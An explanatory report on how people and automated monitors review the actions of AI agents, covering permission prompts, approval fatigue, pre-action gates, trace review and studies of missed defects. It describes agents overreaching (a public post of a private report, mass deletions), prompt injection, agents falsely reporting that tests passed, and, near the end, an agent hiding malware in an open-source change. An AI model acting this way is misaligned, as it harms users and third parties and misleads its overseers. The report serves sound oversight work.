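# Automated and human review of deployed AI agents: where each works and where each fails

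## How the work of AI agents is reviewed

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. A chatbot's mistake does no harm until a person acts on it, but an agent can delete a file, send a message or publish a document itself. Organisations that use agents therefore have people or other AI models approve single actions or read what the agent has done, and many use both. Most figures on how well these checks work come from developers who tested their own products.

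### One session from instruction to result

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company: an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic gives only that outline. Suppose the whole session went like this:

1. An engineer writes that the upload of the test report to the internal drive keeps failing, and asks the agent to fix it and get today's report up.
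2. The agent opens the upload script and the error log. Nothing has changed yet, so a reviewer has little to object to.
3. The agent edits the script and runs it. A reviewer could look at the edit, or at the command, before either takes effect.
4. The upload fails again because the drive rejects the login. The agent prepares a command that would post the report on a public site, where the engineer could fetch it. A reviewer who wants to keep the report private has to act now.
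5. The agent closes with a message that the report is online, and gives the link. A reviewer can still read the message, the changed script or the record of the session, and can take the post down, though nobody will know who copied it in the meantime.

In the real incident an automated check blocked the public post and asked the user what to do next.

A tool call is an action that an agent takes through a tool, such as opening the log or running the script. The trajectory is the full record of the session, including the instruction, the tool calls and their results. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, call much the same material a "log" and include timestamps and error codes in it. A trajectory may also contain the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. In the upload session, this might include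 a remark that the login to the drive is failing and that a public link would work just as well, which would explain the command in step 4. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses automated monitors to check this kind of reasoning for signs that an agent is departing from its user's goals, but warns that this may stop working in future.

Researchers define "agent" differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 products. To be included, a system had to be able to reliably make three tool calls on its own and change things on a computer, among other requirements.

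Some agents work inside a sandbox, an environment that limits, for example, which files they can change and whether their commands can use the network. *Sandbox*, OpenAI's documentation page for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes this from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. A sandbox applies its limits whether or not an action is harmful. One with no network access would have prevented both the public post and the upload that the engineer asked for, so somebody has to decide which actions may go outside the sandbox. For its internal Codex sessions, OpenAI (2026) keeps lists of permitted and blocked network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Sometimes few actions need a decision. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI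 in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed a decision.

### Who reviews, and when

The main forms of review differ in whether the reviewer is a person or a model, and whether the review happens before an action runs or after the session. A model that reviews an agent's work is called an automated auditor. It can be the same model as the working agent, as long as it runs in a separate call with its own instructions.

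| | Before an action runs | After the session |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | Human approval: Anthropic's Claude Code can show a permission prompt, at which the user allows or denies a command. | Reading the record or the result: engineers at Adobe review the finished code changes of an agent that builds and checks pricing pages. |
| **Model** | Pre-action gate, a check that allows, blocks or refers an action: in Codex Auto-review, which Trębacz and colleagues describe, a second model rules on actions that would leave the sandbox. | Automated reading of the record: after a security alert about Codex, a triage model at OpenAI reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. |

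Working systems don't always fit neatly into this grid. A session monitor, an automated auditor that reads whole trajectories, can read them while the session is still running. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that can pause the session at signs that the agent is bypassing a limit and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Such a monitor can't stop an action that has already run, but it can stop the next one. Automated and human review can also be combined through escalation, in which an automated auditor passes a case to a person to decide. The upload incident ended in an escalation.

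Timing matters most when nobody can undo the action. An engineer can restore the old version of an upload script but cannot recall a published report. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the amount of checking an agent needs on the stakes and reversibility of its actions and on how much its design lets it do. It classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. Such actions appear to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts them at 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's public API, and estimates that 73% of calls had a human in the loop in some way. Both figures are rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, made the classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

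A buyer cannot always choose freely among the four arrangements. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that two of the five browser agents in their catalogue gave users no easy way to step in during a run. They found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents in the catalogue.

### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic notes that many of the most advanced agents of 2025 still ran as a single conversation. By February 2026, groups of agents were working together for hours without a person. Most work remained short. The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. By July 2026, OpenAI was describing models whose actions unfold over hours, days or even weeks, and had concluded that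 checking single actions is no longer enough to follow where the whole sequence is heading.

The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity also more than doubled after late 2025, according to Anthropic. The company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review by morning, which leaves little room for asking a person about each command. Agents also have access to systems where an error can do serious damage. In another incident that Anthropic reports from its own offices, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors.

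The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies earlier research on automation to agents. It argues that oversight still falls almost entirely on users, who have hardly any of the tools they need for it and whose critical skills decline with long use of automation. Meanwhile, developers have handed more of the checking to models. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, in which a model checks actions before they run and can block them, the default in Claude Code.

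### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are bad, meaning harmful or beyond anything the user authorised. A reviewer looks at all 1,000 and raises 20 alarms. Eight of the alarms are for bad actions and 12 are for acceptable ones, so the reviewer misses 2 bad actions.

| Measure | What it is | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often bad cases occur among all cases reviewed | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
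| Catch rate, or recall | Share of bad cases that the reviewer stops or flags | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Miss rate | Share of bad cases that get through | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of acceptable cases that the reviewer wrongly stops or flags | 12 of 990 | 1.2% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Coverage | Share of the agent's activity that the reviewer sees at all | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |

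Developers often call the miss rate the "false-negative rate" and the false-alarm rate the "false-positive rate", as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does. The false-alarm rate is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false. Here, the 12 false alarms make up 1.2% of the acceptable actions but 60% of the alarms, because acceptable actions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1.

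Now suppose standing rules allow 400 of the 1,000 actions without review, including 5 of the 10 bad ones. If the reviewer still catches four in five of the bad actions it sees, it stops 4. A test on the reviewed actions would give a catch rate of 80%, but the reviewer would have stopped only 40% of all the bad actions.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when bad actions are this rare. A reviewer that approved everything would be right 990 times in 1,000 and catch none of the bad ones. The approval rate is little more useful to a buyer. In the OpenAI snapshot, the gate denied 7 of the 720 actions that reached it, about 1%. Those counts don't show how many of the 7 were bad, or whether any of the other 713 were.

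Precision is fairly easy to measure, since someone only has to check the alarms. Measuring the catch rate also requires finding the bad actions that raised no alarm. Dubois and colleagues advise reviewing a sample of the unflagged cases too, but this is slow when faults are rare. In the example, a random sample of 100 of the 980 unflagged actions would include at least one of the 2 missed bad actions only about 19% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead computed catch rates on collections of known bad cases, real or constructed, and measured unnecessary blocks separately on ordinary traffic. These figures do not give the precision in use, because precision also depends on the base rate.

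### Overreach, prompt injection and plain mistakes

A catch rate holds for the kind of fault in the test cases, and reviewers of agents look for at least three kinds.

Overreach is an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, taken without outside manipulation. The public post in the upload session is an example. Anthropic gives others from its incident log. An agent told to "clean up old branches" issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Such actions look like reasonable problem-solving, so a reviewer has to compare them with what the user said.

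Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads and meant to redirect the agent. If someone had added a line to the error log telling agents to send the report to an outside address, the upload session might have ended in much the same command, but the agent would have been following a stranger's instruction. A reviewer can sometimes stop the resulting action without seeing the planted text, because sending private data to an unknown address conflicts with the user's request regardless of what prompted it.

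Plain mistakes are errors in work that the user authorised. The repaired script might upload yesterday's report, or an agent might clear a database that it took for a test copy but that colleagues depend on. The command may look proper, so a reviewer needs to know the context or test the result to spot the error. Users often have that context. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic found that 32% served to supply missing technical context or corrections. Plain mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overreach, and the cancelled job could count as either.

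The published error rates differ by kind of fault. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's gate caught 90.3% of constructed overreach cases and 99.3% of constructed prompt injections meant to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt injection figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though they say the gate let most of the missed cases through because they were not serious enough. Anthropic's gate missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and 5.7% of 1,000 constructed attempts to send data outside, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. With only 52 cases, one case changes the overreach rate by about two percentage points. The two companies' overreach figures also cannot be used to rank their products, because OpenAI constructed its cases and Anthropic collected its own from real sessions. Neither company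 gives a separate catch rate for plain mistakes, although Anthropic tuned its gate to catch them as well as overreach.

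## Asking a person to approve each action

With human approval, the engineer would have decided whether to allow the public post in the upload session. They would have seen a command, probably in the middle of other work, and would have had to notice where it was sending the file.

### What a permission prompt shows

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent must get the user's approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic's documentation shows an example prompt for running a project's tests. It has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell), the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`. The user can choose "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" or "No". The prompt also offers to switch the session to auto mode.

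On most prompts the user can add a comment. If the user refuses with a comment, Claude Code passes it to the agent as the reason, and the agent goes on working. If the user refuses without a comment, the agent normally stops. Claude Code also has a built-in list of commands that only read, such as those that list a folder or search a file, and it usually runs these without asking.

Agent products differ in which actions they ask a person to approve. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, they could not set permissions at all, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot once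 created an email draft without asking, although they had chosen the setting "Needs approval". A buyer who wants a person to see every action of a given kind should therefore test the setting rather than rely on its name.

According to Anthropic, auto mode is now Claude Code's default on every plan. The default applies to interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, unless a setting or an administrator overrides it.

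### What "don't ask again" does to later prompts

When a user picks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow-rule in the project's settings, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that project. A rule such as `npm test *` covers the test command with any options the agent adds, because the asterisk stands for any text. An approval to change files lasts only until the session ends. In Copilot CLI, a coding agent from GitHub, the user can approve one command or a whole tool for the rest of the session. If the user permanently approves a web address, the approval covers the whole domain in all the user's sessions.

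When a user clicks to always allow a type of command, they approve commands that the agent has not yet written. The rule matches the text of a command, which can stay the same while its effect changes. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project defines as its tests, and the agent may later edit those tests. A rule for `python *` is even broader because it lets the agent run any Python program.

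If the agent chains several commands together, Claude Code skips the approval prompt only when each command is allowed by itself. A rule that denies a command overrides one that allows it. But a deny rule covers only the form in which the agent usually writes a command, and Anthropic's documentation warns users not to treat it as a security boundary. The documentation recommends a sandbox for a limit that holds however the agent writes the command.

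*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents and their users divide decisions, says these options "silently widen the trusted surface". Coverage, in the sense used in the earlier worked example, falls with each saved rule, and the user gets no message showing by how much. Claude Code has a screen where the user can see all rules and delete them, even while the agent is working. But in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw a session's access to a folder, and an old session still had that access when they reopened it.

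### How people answer prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people give them more thought, though users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous.

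Users' settings are stronger evidence that many of them want to stop answering approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. It does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. It also found that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Using bypass mode may have been reasonable in some of those sessions, because Anthropic recommends it for isolated environments where the agent can do no damage. The company published these figures to explain its move to auto mode, and they cover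 only its own product.

Practitioners describe themselves as more careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some overlap between the answers. These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so they don't measure how many requests anyone read.

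The survey is more useful for showing what makes people check a request closely. Of the respondents, 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all are more willing to grant read-only access. Many also have fixed limits: 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 56.1% would never give it administrator rights, and 23.4% would never let it delete anything. Such limits are hard to keep alongside a broad allow-rule. For example, a developer who would refuse every deletion but has allowed all Python commands has already allowed any Python program to delete data.

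*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have done so. These were 158 confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough; a few reports had both problems. In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off delete protection to let the agent clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

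People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the collection can't show how often sessions without approval prompts do harm, or whether they do more harm than sessions with them. User review was also seldom the only factor. Zhong and colleagues found a cause in the model in 168 reports, and 218 reports had a cause in the surrounding software, including its filters and sandboxes.

### Why people approve what they should refuse

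Approval fatigue is the usual name for the problem, but it covers several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that recurs without consequences. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Because people habituate to familiar prompts, it should help to show fewer of them and to make the few that matter look different.

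Vigilance declines when a person keeps watch for a long time, even if the items differ. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Declining vigilance and habituation explain this drop equally well, because the later prompts were also more familiar. Shorter sessions or a change of reviewer would help only with declining vigilance.

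Psychologists have found that in visual search tasks such as baggage screening, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and tend to stop looking sooner. It is reasonable to expect the same at a permission prompt, where a user may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a bad one, but the studies described here did not vary how often bad requests came up. Rest alone would not remove the effect, since bad requests would be just as rare afterward.

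Even an attentive reader can't properly judge some prompts, because they show a command without its effect. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file and was shown a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but approving it means approving everything in the script. A build command may likewise run code from a component that someone else has tampered with, and that code could read the user's login keys. The survey in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line.

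Time pressure also discourages careful review. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Another, who had three hours to deliver, described reading nothing and shipping the result once it worked. Skipping review can be rational for the user, because every prompt causes a delay and approving any given one unread is unlikely to cause damage.

### When every step is permitted

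A prompt about a single action can also fail because the reason to refuse lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse, even though approving it would send the auditor the raw rows that the user had ruled out.

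Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, meaning that a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the action to earlier ones. A local violation is visible in the action itself, as when the agent proposes to send the file to a forbidden address. A prompt could highlight that address, but for the invoice file it would have to show where the contents came from.

They built an interface for this called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word at the top. Below that, it shows how the agent made the file, with the relevant steps highlighted, and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. A single statement just above the buttons says that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The ledger does not label this a violation, so the user has to compare the statement with the restriction.

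To test it, they recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests from simulated work with email, documents and purchasing, six of which broke the user's restriction. That made 960 decisions, with 120 on unsafe requests and 120 on acceptable ones for each interface.

| Interface | What it added | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
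|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Full details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The user's restriction and all earlier steps in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

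People approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, 39 with the plain log and 29 with the ledger. Most of the fall came with the log, which gave people more information than the prompt. The ledger contains the same facts as the log, so comparing the two tests whether organising those facts better helps. After adjusting for the task, its length, the order of the requests and differences among people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger improved on the log by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 19.7 points to a loss of 3.8, so the ledger's layout may have made no difference to unsafe approvals.

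The interval for comprehension also includes zero. The time saved over the log, about 5 seconds per decision, is somewhat better supported, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds. Both of these interfaces took at least twice as long as the conventional prompt, and participants rated them much more demanding. The ledger did not help with violations that depended on several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a connection that passes through several files.

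The even split between good and bad requests matters more than the small sample when applying these rates elsewhere. If 10 of 1,000 requests were bad, a person with the ledger would, at the study's rates, stop seven or eight of them but also refuse about 140 of the 990 acceptable ones, compared with about 80 with the conventional prompt. But people who rarely see a bad request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

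The volunteers saw statements that the researchers knew to be correct. In use, a program has to find each connection first, and any connection it misses will be absent from the ledger. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested their monitor separately, without people. The monitor is a tracking program that makes no calls to a language model. It records each tool call and which files the agent made from which others, then compares the outcome of the next action with the user's restriction. The result is "allowed", "violation" or, when part of the record is missing, "unknown".

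When used as a gate, the monitor blocked actions it classed as violations or as unknown. The researchers tested it with two small open models as agents, on 24 pairs of scenarios held out from development. Each pair had an attack version and a harmless one. The agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. In 120 harmless runs, each agent completed four fewer tasks with the gate than without it.

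In a further test on 120 violations and 120 acceptable actions, the monitor caught 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms. It caught a smaller share of cumulative violations (69 of 80) than of local ones (38 of 40). Without its memory of earlier steps, it caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. Without the comparison with the user's restriction, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. When the records had gaps, it caught 51, and only 76.7% of harmless tasks were completed because the gate blocks actions the monitor marks "unknown".

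Precision was 95.5%, but half the test cases were again violations. If only one action in 100 were a violation and the catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. A person who received those alarms would soon start approving actions out of habit, which the ledger was meant to stop.

### Deciding what to ask

Answering 100 prompts a day would take about 27 minutes at the conventional interface's median time and 55 minutes at the ledger's. Anthropic mentions dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. A richer prompt such as the ledger's is practical only if the organisation asks for approval much less often.

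One way to reduce approval requests is to prompt only for actions that would leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can usually change files only in its current workspace. But the limits have to suit the work. Zhong and colleagues found reports that sandboxes blocked ordinary tests and builds, and that users turned the protection off after repeated requests to rerun commands without it.

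Another option is to ask about an agent's changes after it has made them but before they become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps all of an agent's changes in a holding area. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. YoloFS interrupts the user only for access that can't be undone, such as reading a login key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as with the usual approval prompts, and users had to step in less. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed it in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The developers ran these tests themselves. A holding area for files also doesn't stop an agent from sending an email or making a payment.

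When an action needs approval, the prompt can restate the user's own restriction in one line. Otherwise, a user who set the restriction an hour ago has to remember it. Hossain and colleagues' log showed the restriction together with the history of earlier steps, so how much the restriction helps by itself is unknown. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also say whether an action can be undone and how, with a stronger warning if it can't. They found that practitioners give a lot of weight to whether an action can be undone. For example, deleting a file is a different decision when a backup can restore it.

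Refusals need as much care as approvals. After an interviewee debugging with Codex refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and tried another approach. He could not tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one command from refusing the whole approach. In Claude Code, a user can approximate this by adding a comment, for instance that the report must not leave the company, although the agent is not bound by it.

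Software that learns from past answers could reduce prompts further, but Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A tool that treats such approvals as preferences would turn the user's least careful decisions into standing rules. Asking users to write the rules themselves may not save many prompts. Salerno and colleagues report that participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) could set rules in advance but chose "ask" for most of them.

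Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one that people seem to take more seriously. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal but does not edit the source, and the user can change the proposal before accepting it. The first option for accepting normally starts auto mode, or turns off further prompts if the session began with bypass mode enabled. The user can instead choose to approve each edit by hand. A plan also covers only what the agent expects to do. In the upload session, the engineer would have approved a plan to repair the script and upload the report. That plan would not have included the public site, because the agent turned to it only after the second upload had failed.

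## Having a person read the record or the result

An engineer who reviews the upload session afterwards can see everything the agent did, and can take longer than at a permission prompt because the agent isn't waiting for an answer. What they find depends a good deal on whether they read the agent's closing message, the changed script or the whole trajectory.

### The agent's own report

The closing message is the quickest to read, but the agent wrote it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the recorded tool calls in 5,115 sessions between real developers and coding agents. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the calls in its session. Some omission is inevitable, since the median session had 59 calls and the median message made four claims. The amount omitted is also a weak sign of trouble. When developers later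 changed or removed the agent's code, the message had left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the calls than in other sessions.

Unsupported claims are a bigger problem. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had opened a numbered request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found many claims like these when they checked 99 by hand, but they had not drawn the sample to estimate how often they occur.

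They also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what the agent had done. They could compare only the order of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Still, users should not treat a report that matches the plan they approved as evidence that the agent followed it.

A person can sometimes tell that an agent's report is wrong just by looking at the result. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes two cases, chosen as illustrations, in which the agent's final answer contradicted the state of the website. In one, the page still showed a pending status when the agent gave its answer.

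### Finding errors in a trace

Many agent products also display a trace, a list of the agent's steps with explanations and often screenshots. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people find errors using a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code.

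In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a site's tuna appetisers. The hardest task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three users noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another user saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

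Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter summaries by hand for the second study. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes that mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how the agent carried out each one.

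For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace, so that clicking a requirement opened the matching step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the redesigned display. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
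|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught no more errors with the redesign. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody rejected a correct answer. Those who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but the 95% interval for that effect includes zero.

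With the redesigned display, confidence rose most among people who were wrong. Their confidence rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the size of the rise is very uncertain. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a correct one, so an organisation could have sent the doubtful cases to a second reader. That difference disappeared with the redesigned display.

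The researchers suspect that the green check marks were the cause. They had marked the requirements according to the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark. A buyer offered a summary like this should ask whether the marks depend on anything besides the agent's account.

### Silent defects

A silent defect is a fault that raises no error and passes the available tests. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some had knowingly skipped checks on unimportant work, while others realised only later that they had checked too little. One began checking again after an AI cited a nonexistent article.

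The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed the supplied checks in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

People easily identified the visible failures, which came with a comment that exposed the problem, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect.

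In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got towards a test of this kind:

| How far the checking went | Cases, of 71 |
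|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from it | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without a targeted test. Very few skipped checking altogether, but in 23 cases they did only a generic check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they had the evidence but missed what it meant.

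The catch rate depends heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The 39% is therefore specific to these six defects, and it comes from sessions where two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code. People who rarely encountered faults would probably check less carefully.

Feedback seems to have helped. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks and then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36, though practice may account for some of the gain. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. A visible failure had a shorter effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the drop is only suggestive.

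Experienced developers also rely on tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, including 12 at Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Relying on tests in this way misses every silent defect, since silent defects by definition pass the tests.

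### Preventing bad actions and correcting them

People who watch an agent at work can step in earlier, but they still have to recognise the problem. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how much they delegated and how closely the user stayed involved. The strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more reliably than it affected whether users corrected them. Agents took fewer such actions under plan-based strategies, but users' success at stepping in did not improve to the same extent.

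Suppose, for example, that agents take a problematic action in 20 of 100 sessions without a plan and in 10 with one, and users correct 40% of these actions either way. The number of uncorrected actions falls from 12 to 6, which is a real benefit, but users are no more likely to correct any given problematic action. An organisation that counts only the uncorrected actions might conclude that its users had become better reviewers, and then rely on them for cases that no plan foresees.

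In interviews, Chen and colleagues found that whether users stepped in at a risky moment depended partly on whether it seemed to need a decision. Giving users more controls does not help if they see no reason to use them.

### A malicious change that people caught

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on simulated company networks and gave them access to the open internet. One agent, running Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos 5, mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the exercise. It proposed a change to the project's code, with malware hidden beside a working bug fix. AISI reports that a human maintainer caught the malware and refused to approve the change.

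The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that a second person, a bystander, read the diff, the line-by-line list of changes, and warned publicly that the code was malicious. The maintainer then closed the request. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* also credits a separate user with the warning. The agent kept trying for 34 hours, revising the code whenever someone objected and insisting that it was sound. iTnews reports that AISI's staff found out through a security monitoring alert and stopped the runs within about an hour.

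We can't estimate a catch rate from one success, especially since malicious changes that nobody notices go unreported. But the case helps explain why reading can work much better than it did in the studies.

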